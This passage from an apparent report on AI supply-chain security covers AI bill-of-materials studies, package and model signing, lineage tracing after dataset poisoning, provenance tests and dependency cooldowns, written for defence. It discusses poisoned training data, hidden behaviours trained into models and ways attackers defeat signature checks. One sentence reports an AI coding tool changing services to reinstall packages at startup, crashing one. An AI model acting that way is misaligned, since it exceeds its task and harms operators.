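*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measures how much information is available for public models. The researchers started with 2,942,466 models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on each. This free tool reads a model's page and settings and produces an AI SBOM in CycloneDX format.

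The generator also scores each AI SBOM out of 100. It awards up to 20 points each for the required structure, general metadata and basic identification. The model card, which covers topics such as training data and limitations, is worth up to 30 points, and links to outside sources are worth up to 10. Within each category, the score depends on the share of fields present. The generator then deducts 5 percent or more if several important fields are missing.

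The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Even these modest scores are inflated, because every AI SBOM got the full 20 points for structure, which the generator supplies itself. The average model card score was only 19.5 percent of the available points.

| Field | Share of AI SBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
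| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

Almost every AI SBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The generator also has a field for autonomy, the subject the G7 left out, but that field was empty in every SBOM.

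The zeros are probably due to the generator as well as the publishers. Hugging Face's model card template has a section on a model's uses, and it's hard to believe that this section was blank for all of the nearly 98,000 models. The generator may have missed the information or put it in the wrong field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may have affected which fields appear. The same problem could have lowered some of the other figures. The figures therefore show what an operator would get from this tool, and publishers may have disclosed more.

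The study doesn't show whether popular models have better documentation, because the researchers used download counts only to choose their sample. The 269 highest-scoring models came mostly from well-known families such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and many were converted or shrunken copies. That doesn't mean these families are better documented, because people publish many copies of famous models and the researchers didn't report what share of those copies scored badly.

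Publishers who documented one aspect of an AI system tended to document others. Of the AI SBOMs with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49 percent listed technical limitations, compared with only 7 percent of those with neither.

### Collecting the information automatically

A generator that reads finished model pages can't recover details that developers left out of them. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects information from the systems developers use during training. It takes training settings and performance measures directly from the experiment tracker MLflow, and can also query GitHub, Hugging Face and the dataset-sharing site Kaggle.

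The user lists one or more sources for each SPDX field, in order of priority. If MLflow doesn't record a model's licence, for example, AIGen can look in the GitHub repository. For fields that need prose, such as limitations, a language model reads the code and documentation and writes a summary. This model can run locally, so private code doesn't have to leave the company. If a required field is still empty, AIGen logs the gap for a person to fill.

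The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects, ran AIGen on them and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59 percent perfect and another 32 percent good, with only minor omissions. Settings and measurements copied from structured sources were consistently perfect. Fields written by the language model were less reliable, because it occasionally invented details or lost context in long files. Limitations were especially difficult, because a project's code and documentation often don't explain where its model will fail. An invented limitation can be worse than an empty field, because the reader has no reason to ask what is missing.

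The test was small, and the researchers graded their own tool. Their language model had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might write better summaries. AIGen could help the developer who fine-tuned the support model, but the company has no access to that developer's MLflow server.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead collects information while a system runs. It is meant for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records. Automated agents list the installed packages before a job starts and track which libraries and models it loads. They also record hashes of the model, the container and the results. This can catch components that an SBOM made during the build would miss.

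With these records, the researchers rebuilt the software for their jobs in four separate environments with 98.7 percent fidelity. When they matched components to known vulnerabilities, 96.2 percent of the matches were correct, and they found 91.4 percent of the vulnerabilities present. Most of the misses came from undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers. The time an analyst spent on each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

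The 96.2 percent figure is compatible with the high rate of false alerts that Zhou and colleagues found, because it doesn't measure whether the program ever runs the faulty part. The results also come from controlled tests that replayed prepared jobs, including one with a cancer prediction model far simpler than a language model, so they show that the method can work, but not how well it would keep up with a busy commercial service.

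### Are claims that nobody can check worth recording?

Much of an AI SBOM consists of statements that only the developer can make. They are worth collecting mainly because a standard field makes missing information visible. A reader may not notice that a long model page never mentions the training data, but an empty dataset field is obvious, and a program can find thousands of them. A company considering the model can then ask the developer to fill in the field or choose another model. If the developer fills it in and the answer later proves false, the company has a written statement to point to.

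Critics can object that a completed field inspires more confidence than it deserves. The company can verify a hash by computing it from the file, and it can read the licence, but it can't identify every training dataset from the weights. If the developer forgets or conceals a dataset, the AI SBOM looks just as complete. Someone who trained a hidden behaviour into a model would be unlikely to list the examples they used to do it.

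Honest developers may also have reasons to leave fields empty. A detailed list of training data could help a competitor or give a copyright holder evidence for a lawsuit, and a hospital may have to keep patients' records confidential. Others don't know what to enter. Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two datasets that much image-recognition research depends on, don't fully disclose their sources. A machine-learning engineer at a startup told them that the company usually put off documentation, so the engineer then spent a lot of time explaining the work.

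Radanliev and colleagues propose a compromise for confidential data. The developer records an identifier for the dataset, its hash and the conditions for access, but doesn't publish the data. An auditor with access could later confirm that the dataset matches the hash. This wouldn't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Signed records of the training process are meant to address that problem.

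The fields are useful if the company distinguishes what it has checked from what it has taken on trust. It should give more weight to an admission than to a reassurance, because a developer has little reason to invent a problem. The company can reject a model whose developer discloses that the training data included stolen emails, but a developer's statement that the data contained nothing harmful doesn't remove the need to test the model.

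### When the model behind a service changes

An AI SBOM can become inaccurate within a week of being made. Recording the downloaded model's commit identifier limits this problem. If the developer uploads new weights or edits the chat template, the new version gets a different identifier, and the company's entry still describes the version it runs.

The commercial model has no equivalent safeguard. The company can't compute a hash of weights it doesn't have, so under the G7 guidance it should mark the hash as unknown. The version may be only the name the provider sells the model under, and the provider can put a different model behind that name. A change like the fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers could leave every entry in the company's AI SBOM unchanged. The provider could also change its safety filters or its own hidden instructions without replacing the model.

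Only the provider knows what it changed, so a better format can't solve this. The company can reduce the uncertainty by requesting a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, and recording when it last confirmed the entry. The gateway can also log the model name that the provider returns with each answer. To notice unannounced changes, the company has to ask the model the same test questions every day and compare the scores. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so a lasting shift in the scores matters more than one odd reply. After such a shift, the company should mark the entry as outdated and ask the provider what happened.

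SBOM entries for the company's own components can go out of date just as quickly. A developer can edit the assistant's prompt without rebuilding a container, so an AI SBOM generated only during the build may soon describe an old prompt. If the company keeps its prompts in Git and records the commit with each deployment, it can later identify which prompt the assistant was using when it gave a particular answer.

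## Can signatures and lineage records show where a model or package came from?

An AI SBOM may name a model's developer and training data, but the company behind the support assistant has to take most of that on trust. Signatures and lineage records let the company check some of it. They provide evidence for different claims, and people often mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

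| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the file changed? | A hash recorded earlier | Whether the file was safe when someone recorded the hash |
| Who published it? | A signature | Whether the contents are safe, and whether an intruder was using the publisher's systems |
| What was it made from? | A provenance attestation for a package, or lineage records for a model | Whether the ingredients were safe, and whether the record is complete |

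A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a file was built, and from what source. Lineage is the recorded chain from datasets, code and base models to a deployed model.

### Signing without a permanent key

A traditional signing key is a secret that a project has to guard for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces it with a key that a build job uses once. For a package built on GitHub, it works like this:

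1. GitHub gives the build job a short-lived token that identifies the workflow, such as release.yml in a particular repository.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow.
4. The job signs the file and discards the secret key.
5. The signature goes into a public log, which anyone can search.

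The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out that the certificate expires in minutes, so there is no key to steal. People can still check the signature years later because the log shows that the job signed the file while the certificate was valid.

A project can also watch the log for signatures it didn't expect. This works best for projects that release rarely. LiteLLM was publishing more often than usual in the week of the October attack, so one more signed release might not have stood out.

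### Attestations on PyPI

PyPI (2024) describes attestations as a verifiable link between a file and the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. For example, the attestation for version 0.0.29 of PyPI's attestation library names the source archive, gives its hash and identifies the publisher as the release.yml workflow in the pypi/pypi-attestations repository. A user can hash the downloaded archive and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement.

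PyPI verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. It introduced this rule after reviewing the older PGP signatures on its site, many of which neither PyPI nor users could verify.

PyPI's check can't establish whether the signer is the one a user expects. PyPI's *Security model* suggests that a user could trust the first identity they see for a project. The user's software can then automatically detect a later release that comes from a different identity or has no attestation. This wouldn't have helped in the March LiteLLM attack, because attestations require a Trusted Publisher, which LiteLLM adopted only afterwards. Its earlier releases therefore had no attestations to compare against.

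Attestations also help investigators. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity during the Ultralytics attack because the project used Trusted Publishers and attestations. The first malicious releases came through the project's genuine workflow. The attacker later uploaded two more with an old PyPI token, and those had no attestations.

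Adoption of attestations is growing from a low base. When they launched in November 2024, projects had uploaded over 20,000, but only 20 of the 360 top packages had any, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Projects that use Trusted Publishers with the standard GitHub action now produce attestations by default, as Sigstore explains. More than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishers by the end of 2025, according to PyPI. Trusted Publishers accounted for about 30 percent of new file uploads in May 2026, so roughly 70 percent of new files could not have had an attestation.

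### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of requirements maintained under the OpenSSF, grades how much a user can rely on a build's provenance:

| Build level | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a record of how it made the package | Helps people find mistakes, though the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Makes later changes to the record detectable |
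| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's build steps | Makes it much harder for a malicious build step to forge the record |

After March, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so users could confirm that a release came from the company. But a build can meet SLSA's Level 3 even if its source code is malicious. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for source code, whose highest level requires a second trusted person to review changes.

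### What the October signature proved

KIberblick reported that the signature and origin of LiteLLM 1.107.0 both looked correct. An attacker had pointed the official pipeline at the repository Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The signature showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had made the release, but not that anyone at LiteLLM had approved the source code.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack, recommended Trusted Publishers because they eliminate that attack vector. Trusted Publishers offered no protection in October, when the genuine pipeline published the release.

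Checking the signature on the container image would not have revealed a problem either. One command that LiteLLM gave its users downloaded the public key from the company's GitHub repository, under the tag of the release they were checking. Anyone with the owner's token might have been able to replace both the key and the tag, although the attacker in October didn't need to.

LiteLLM replaced that key on 23 October, after the attack, and users then needed a way to tell that the new one was genuine. A week later, LiteLLM announced that GitHub now showed the change as verified, and it published the new key's fingerprint.

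Since November, LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key. The December command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) checks that the signature came from the release.yml workflow in the project-releaser repository. LiteLLM's code is in a separate repository, which a signature naming only the release workflow doesn't identify. If another attacker redirected project-releaser to different code, the resulting image could still pass the check.

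### Checks that could have exposed the mismatch

Comparing the release with the official source code did expose it. Singh compared the hash of every file in the release's source archive with those of the files in LiteLLM's public repository. The archive didn't match the commit tagged as version 1.107.0. It was closest to a commit made nearly two hours later, but five files had been edited. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added a line, found in no public commit, that made the build tool copy a "cook" folder into the finished package.

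A tool that flagged every difference would also have flagged LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so a useful tool has to allow for the changes a project normally makes during a build. It must also check the wheels that people install, because the source archive left out the malicious folder. All seven wheels contained the three malicious files and listed them by name.

Compiled code is harder to compare with its source. If a build is reproducible, anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. An independent group can then rebuild a release and compare hashes. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as including the build time in the file. The group also has to decide for itself which source to use. A group that rebuilt LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the attacker's repository could have reproduced the malware and reported a match.

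An attacker with the owner's token can switch off any check that depends on the project's GitHub settings:

| Check | Would it have exposed or stopped the October release? | Could the owner's token defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of changes to the release repository | It stopped the first attempt | Yes, and it did |
| Release approval from a device in LiteLLM's office | Probably, if the team had not relaxed the rule | Yes |
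| Source comparison inside the pipeline | Yes | Yes, by removing the comparison |
| Source comparison by an outsider | Yes | Only by putting the malicious code in the official repository, where others could see it |
| Independent rebuild from the official source | Yes, if the build was reproducible | Only in the same way |
| A second signature with a key kept outside GitHub | Yes, if users required it and the signer checked the source | No |

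The outside checks take time, so they protect only users who wait for the results. A second signature can also become a formality if the signer approves whatever the pipeline produces. PyPI warns that attestations don't replace basic precautions such as limiting who can start a release.

### Signing a model

Models need a slightly different procedure because they usually consist of many files. In April 2025 the OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, developed with companies including Google and NVIDIA. If the developer who fine-tuned the support model used it, the process would be:

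1. The tool computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the configuration and the files that split text into pieces.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with a traditional key, and publishes the signature beside the model.
4. The company decides in advance whose signature it will accept.
5. Before loading the model, the company's copy of the tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. By default, it rejects the model if a file is missing, changed or new.

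Signing the manifest protects the whole model with one signature, so an attacker can't, for example, keep the signed weights and swap in a malicious configuration file. The company should load the local copy it checked, since a second download could bring different files.

The procedure would also catch someone who took over an abandoned Hugging Face account name and published a replacement model, unless they could sign as the original developer. It would not catch a dishonest developer. For example, the attacker who published a GGUF model and later changed its chat template could have signed the new version too.

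Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A signature on the support model would protect the company only if its loading process rejected unsigned copies.

Reproducible builds are much less practical for models. Repeating a large training run could cost millions of dollars, and graphics cards can produce slightly different results from the same calculation when they add the numbers in a different order. The company therefore needs records of how the model was made.

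### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Lineage records form a directed graph. Each dataset, piece of code and model is a point, with an arrow to everything made from it. If the records keep versions separate, the graph has no loops, because a version can't be used to make something that existed before it.

Suppose the company uses five models, and researchers discover that someone planted harmful examples in version 2 of a public dataset called tickets. The company's records contain these entries:

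| Item | How it was made | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| support-7b | Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on tickets v2 | None |
| support-small | A shrunken copy of support-7b | Support assistant |
| writer-7b | Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on tickets v1 | Newsletters |
| blend-7b | The averaged weights of support-7b and writer-7b | Email drafts |
| sample-replies | A dataset generated by support-7b | None |
| sorter-1b | A new model trained on sample-replies | Sorting complaints |
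| search-1b | A new model trained on the manuals and tested on tickets v2 | Searching the manuals |

An auditor would follow the arrows from the poisoned dataset:

1. The only model trained on tickets v2 is support-7b.
2. The items made from support-7b are support-small, blend-7b and sample-replies.
3. The only item made from any of those is sorter-1b.
4. Nothing comes from sorter-1b, so the search ends.
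5. The affected models in use are support-small, blend-7b and sorter-1b.

The auditor can leave out writer-7b because its developer used the earlier, clean version of the dataset. Search-1b wasn't trained on tickets v2, but the company should repeat its tests because the poisoned examples may have distorted the scores. If the records had shown only that a model "used tickets", the auditor could not have made either distinction.

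The complaint sorter would be the easiest to overlook because its developer never trained it on tickets v2. It is connected to that dataset only through training text that another model wrote. If the developer had recorded this text as "synthetic replies" without naming the model that generated it, the search would have missed the complaint sorter.

The company now knows which three models to withdraw or test first, though a model on the list may not have learned the harmful behaviour. Averaging the weights of two models could weaken it, for instance. The same search works for a flaw in training code if the records include the code's exact version.

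### TAIBOM and Atlas

Ordinary lineage records can be wrong, or someone can edit them later. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing every part of the lineage graph. For each training dataset, the system records a hash, a source address, a licence and the time of access. It links the datasets to the training code, the configuration, the resulting weights and the deployed system. An auditor can then use the signatures to check that the weights in use are the ones in the record.

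The researchers published software for TAIBOM but reported no measurements. They instead compared its features with those of model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX in four situations: declaring training data, investigating poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing vulnerable code. They judged TAIBOM superior in all four. They understated what SPDX can do, since version 3.0 can already link a model to its training data.

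TAIBOM's support for detecting poisoned data is also limited, because it can't reveal harmful examples that were already in a dataset when someone signed it. Its records would help an auditor find the affected models afterwards, but Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for withdrawing trust from a poisoned dataset to future work.

One suggestion for datasets too large to sign in full is to sign a sample, but this could miss a small attack. If the owner signed a random 1 percent of a dataset's blocks and an attacker altered 100 blocks, there would be about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that the sample included none of the altered blocks. An attacker who could see which blocks the owner had signed could alter only unsigned ones.

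*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) focuses more on how the records are created. Atlas collects signed information about datasets, models and each step that transforms them, from training to deployment, and uses transparency logs to make later changes detectable. It also uses trusted hardware, which can run a program in isolation and sign a statement identifying that program. A company could then get evidence from the processor that a particular training program ran, instead of relying entirely on the developer's word. The developer can still keep the data private.

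The Atlas researchers built a prototype from existing open-source tools and tested it on two machine-learning pipelines. The tests show that the parts can work together, but two pipelines are too few to show how well the system would work across the variety of real AI development. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker.

### Can tests recover missing lineage?

Most published models have no signed lineage, so researchers have looked for traces of ancestry in the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares models' weights. Developers normally start a new model with random weights, but a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and remains detectably similar to them even after long training.

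The researchers estimate how much similarity could arise by chance by shuffling the units inside many of one model's layers. These units have no natural order, so shuffling them doesn't change the model's answers. Under the researchers' assumptions, each shuffled copy is as likely a result of training as the original. They then measure how closely the original and each copy match a second model. If the original is a closer match than all of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1 in 100, meaning two independently trained models would produce such a result at most 1 percent of the time.

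The researchers applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The result doesn't depend on what data the developers used, so two independent models trained on the same text should not look related. But a company that checks many models needs a stricter threshold than 1 in 100, because at that level it should expect up to ten false matches among 1,000 unrelated pairs.

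Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats simpler tests. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that first matches units by how they respond to inputs. It still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. They can't prove that the test's error rate is exact, though it behaved as expected in their experiments.

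These tests require both models' weights, which commercial providers usually don't share. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives the same prompts to a suspected descendant, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models, the test classifies it as a descendant.

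On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the reported descendants were real, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all the descendants. If 40 descendants of a poisoned model were in use, an auditor could expect to miss four to eight. The share of false reports would rise if few of the models searched were related. The method assumes that the comparison group is unrelated and that fine-tuning hasn't changed the answers too much. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

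In the tickets example, the weight test should connect support-small to support-7b if it can read the compressed weights. It would also connect writer-7b to support-7b because both started from Qwen-7B, even though writer-7b never used the poisoned data. It would show no connection to sorter-1b, because its developer trained it from new random weights. Without records of the training data, the auditor would wrongly suspect writer-7b and miss sorter-1b, which is affected.

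## What changes when a team runs its own package mirror, builds and model registry?

Hashes, signatures and lineage records protect a company only if they are checked every time, and few companies can be sure that every developer and build job does this. A company with its own package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages in place of PyPI, can check each release once, before anyone installs it. Running its own builds and model registry gives it similar control over containers and models.

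Anyone can install a new release from PyPI or npm within seconds of its publication, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*. A private mirror can delay new releases before they reach the company's machines, much as Linux distributions have long done. When a Debian maintainer uploads a package, it goes first to an unstable branch and reaches the testing branch two to ten days later.

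### One package and one model on their way to production

Suppose the company wants a new LiteLLM release and a new version of its fine-tuned support model. With a full set of internal tools, both would go through seven steps:

1. A developer requests an exact version of LiteLLM and an exact commit of the model, so no tool can substitute whatever is newest.
2. An internal server downloads the files into a quarantine area that build machines can't read. JFrog's Artifactory, Sonatype's Nexus Repository and the free program devpi can hold the packages, and a locked storage folder is enough for the model. Nothing in quarantine can run on a machine that holds keys.
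3. Scanners examine the files. pip-audit looks for known vulnerabilities, GuardDog for signs of malware in packages, and ModelScan for dangerous instructions in model files.
4. A person reviews the warnings and any new dependencies, tests the model's answers, and approves or rejects the request. This keeps an unfamiliar package from slipping in behind a familiar one.
5. The server moves the approved files to storage where nobody can overwrite them, and the developer records their hashes in Git. If someone later swaps a file, the hash check fails.
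6. A build machine without internet access assembles the container. pip's `--no-index` option restricts it to files already on the machine, and `--require-hashes` turns on hash checking. Malicious code that runs during the build can't download more code or send secrets out.
7. Production servers accept only containers and models from the company's own registry, such as Harbor, and request them by digest. Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, can reject all other containers, so nobody can deploy one straight from a public site.

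A team needs to be as careful with its scanners as with the packages they check. A compromised scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing token in March, so the machine that runs the scanners should hold no credentials. Simple rules can also catch malware that no scanner recognises yet. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the .pth file in version 1.82.8 was 34,628 bytes and encoded twice. An ordinary .pth file has a line or two, so a rule that holds back any release with a large or encoded .pth file would have stopped this version. It would have missed version 1.82.7, which had no .pth file.

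Approving a package or script offers little protection if it can still download new code afterward. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script for AI agents named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer could not have found the malicious code because it didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish it later, and uv, an installer that many Python teams use instead of pip, would fetch it the next time the script ran. If uv could reach only the company's approved packages, it could not fetch the malicious version.

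Cutting off the network also reveals software that downloads files at unexpected moments. LiteLLM's *v1.92.1* release notes describe a fix that put the gateway's database tools at a fixed place inside the container, so that it could set up a new database without outside access. The security company Semgrep found a similar problem while changing package managers. An AI coding tool had altered some services so that they reinstalled their packages at startup instead of using the ones from the build. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that the automated tests passed, but one service ran in read-only containers, so the installation failed and the service crashed for a few minutes. In writable containers with internet access, the change might have gone unnoticed.

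### How a private index can still allow dependency confusion

The PyTorch attack worked because pip searched a private index and PyPI together and gave neither priority. Pointing pip only at the company's mirror doesn't always fix this, because many mirrors offer one address that combines internal packages with those from PyPI. Suppose the company has an internal package called support-tools, at version 1.4, and an attacker publishes version 99.0 of a package with the same name on PyPI. If the mirror merges the two lists, pip finds both versions at one trusted address and installs 99.0. Every developer's settings still look correct because the lists are merged on the server.

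The company therefore needs a rule that stops the mirror from fetching a package from PyPI if its name is on the internal index. devpi applies this rule by default, and administrators can set up equivalents in Artifactory and Nexus. On the developer's side, uv offers some protection because it normally takes a package only from the first index that lists its name, but this doesn't help if one index already combines both sources. To test the rule, the company can publish an empty package with a high version number on PyPI under one of its internal names, then check which version its build machines install.

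Exceptions to a cooldown can undo its protection. Semgrep exempted its internal index from its one-week delay so that employees would not have to wait a week for each other's changes. It warns companies to think twice about doing the same if their private registry also mirrors public packages. On such a registry, the exemption would let a public release through minutes after publication.

### What a model registry adds

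A folder of approved models doesn't record who approved each one or why. In MLflow's model registry, each model has numbered versions, and a version can link to the training run that produced it, including the run's settings and test scores. The team gives one version an alias such as "production", and the inference server loads whichever version has that alias. To undo a bad update, the team moves the alias back. Like a Git tag, an alias can be moved, and anyone who can move it can change the live model, so only a few people should have that permission.

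The support model came from an outside developer, so the company has no training run to link to. It can log its own tests as a run instead and add the model's Hugging Face commit. For the search model behind the vector database, the registry entry should also identify the index built with it, so that a rollback restores both.

Alternatively, the company can package a model in the standard format for container images, using a tool such as ORAS or KitOps, and store it beside its containers.

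| | MLflow's registry | Model stored in a container registry |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies a version | A name and a number; the files are in separate storage | A digest computed from the contents |
| Training history | A link to the run, with settings and scores | Only what the team attaches |
| Access rules | Separate from those for containers | The same as for containers |
| Rollback | Move the alias to an earlier version | Deploy the earlier digest |
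| Main weakness | Someone with access to the storage may be able to change the files behind a version number | Little help in comparing models |

The digest is safer for production, while MLflow is better for choosing between models. A company can use both by choosing a version in MLflow, packaging it, and recording the digest in that version's MLflow entry. It should not rely on MLflow's model "signature", which describes the model's inputs and outputs and is not a cryptographic signature.

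### How many attacks would a cooldown have stopped?

A cooldown gives other people time to discover a malicious release before the company installs it. According to Nesbitt, pip has been able to enforce a rolling cooldown since version 26.1. The Python package managers uv and Poetry can also enforce one. The table compares delays of one, three and seven days with the timing of six attacks from earlier sections whose timing is known.

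| Attack | Time until removal or public warning | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | 5 to 6 days | No | No | Stopped |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | 9 days, until the public malware record | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| telnyx, March 2026 | Nearly 3 h 45 min | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min for container images | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
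| agent-framework, November 2026 | At most 55 min | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

A one-day delay would have stopped four of the six attacks. A three-day delay would have stopped the same four, and a seven-day delay would also have stopped torchtriton. The sample is small and excludes undiscovered attacks.

The security engineer William Woodruff found a similar pattern among ten supply-chain attacks, most of them unrelated to AI. According to a passage insanitybit (2025) quotes in *On Dependency Cooldowns*, eight had windows of less than a week, and a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one. Heffner, in *Patch fast let it bake*, cites a StepSecurity report that most malicious releases are discovered within 24 hours. PyPI's slowest response to a malware report in 2025 took four days, so a seven-day delay would still have left three days for someone to notice and report the package.

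insanitybit rejects Woodruff's inference, because nobody knows how these attacks would have gone if cooldowns had been standard. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, makes a moral objection as well. In Paterson's view, people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, who get hacked so that the malware is found.

Both objections are strongest when a victim discovers the attack. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a bug crashed a user's machine, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* concludes that "we got lucky". But automated scanners can examine a package without installing it on a working machine. Heffner reports that the security company Socket flagged a malicious version of axios, a popular JavaScript library, about six minutes after publication, though it stayed available for about three hours. As long as security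 companies scan new releases immediately, cooldowns should keep working even if nearly everyone adopts them. A company that scans packages in its own quarantine and reports what it finds also helps detect malicious releases.

Few projects used cooldowns before Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, made a three-day delay the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. In the ten months to April 2026, 135 of them, about 9 percent, turned on the cooldown. Of the general delays that adopters kept, 64.3 percent were seven days. Of the 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from a code-checking tool, which suggests that warnings and defaults work better than advice.

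A cooldown is less reliable for build steps that come from GitHub. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot measures their age from the date of the tagged commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. Pinning the exact commit is safer. Rivera (2026), in *A Cooldown Is Not a Sourcing Strategy*, objects more generally that a release's newness is a symptom of the risk, not its cause. Rivera writes for ActiveState, which sells managed open-source packages, but postmark-mcp supports the point, because its users needed to find out who had published the package and would not have learned that by waiting a week.

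### Security fixes that can't wait

A cooldown also delays security fixes. Real Python warns that AI makes it easy to turn a published fix into a working attack, so attacks now arrive within hours of a fix and sometimes before it.

Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates* lists 79 LiteLLM security fixes in one month. If fixes were published at an even rate, a user who delayed updates by seven days would always be missing about 18 of them. More than a quarter of the 79 were general hardening, so far fewer than 18 would be urgent, but one serious unpatched flaw in a gateway is enough to put the user at risk.

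Some tools make exceptions to the cooldown automatically. Dependabot ignores it for security updates, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts it if the installed version has a published security advisory. An advisory is a better trigger than the release notes, because an attacker with a stolen token can describe malware as an urgent fix. A user who treated every new LiteLLM version as urgent could easily have installed the malicious 1.107.0.

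An exception for the support assistant's gateway should therefore cover one exact version and require an advisory and a second person's approval. Semgrep lets its developers make their own exceptions because it sees the cooldown as a safe default rather than rigid governance. For one recently installed package, it set a fixed cutoff date instead of a permanent exception, so later releases stayed blocked.

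The company can also limit how much new code comes with an urgent fix. LiteLLM adds security fixes to its last four release lines, so a user can often install a fixed version of the line they already run. If that version has to be scanned first, the company can turn off the affected feature or block outside access to the gateway in the meantime.

### Giving some users the fix first

LiteLLM set up its private registry because anyone can ask an AI model to compare a new release with the old code and identify the flaw it fixes. In October, LiteLLM (2026) tested the idea on a flaw that affected only gateways with an enterprise licence. An attacker with network access to such a gateway could become its administrator without logging in and, on some installations, then run code on the machine.

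LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October, gave enterprise customers access to a temporary registry, and published the fix on 27 October. A permanent registry opened on 12 November. LiteLLM considers the trial a success, but the team had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks on fixes for older versions. The embargo also lasted a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to make sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it.

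The October break-in happened during this embargo. The extra workload may have contributed, since LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, though the company doesn't draw that connection. An embargo depends on the security of the supplier's accounts. If the unpublished fix was in LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, the attacker could have read it with an owner's stolen token. Wang mentions no theft of the fix, and reports that on LiteLLM's other internal systems the attacker mainly looked for keys to model providers.

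The trial didn't disadvantage open-source users, because the flaw didn't affect them. A future flaw may affect everyone, and then those without access to the private registry will stay vulnerable without knowing it. They are no worse off than before the discovery as long as the fix stays secret, but every extra customer who receives it makes a leak more likely. LiteLLM is considering how to include open-source users. A short embargo with an end date that slow customers can't extend would limit the harm to those left out.

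### What the extra machinery costs

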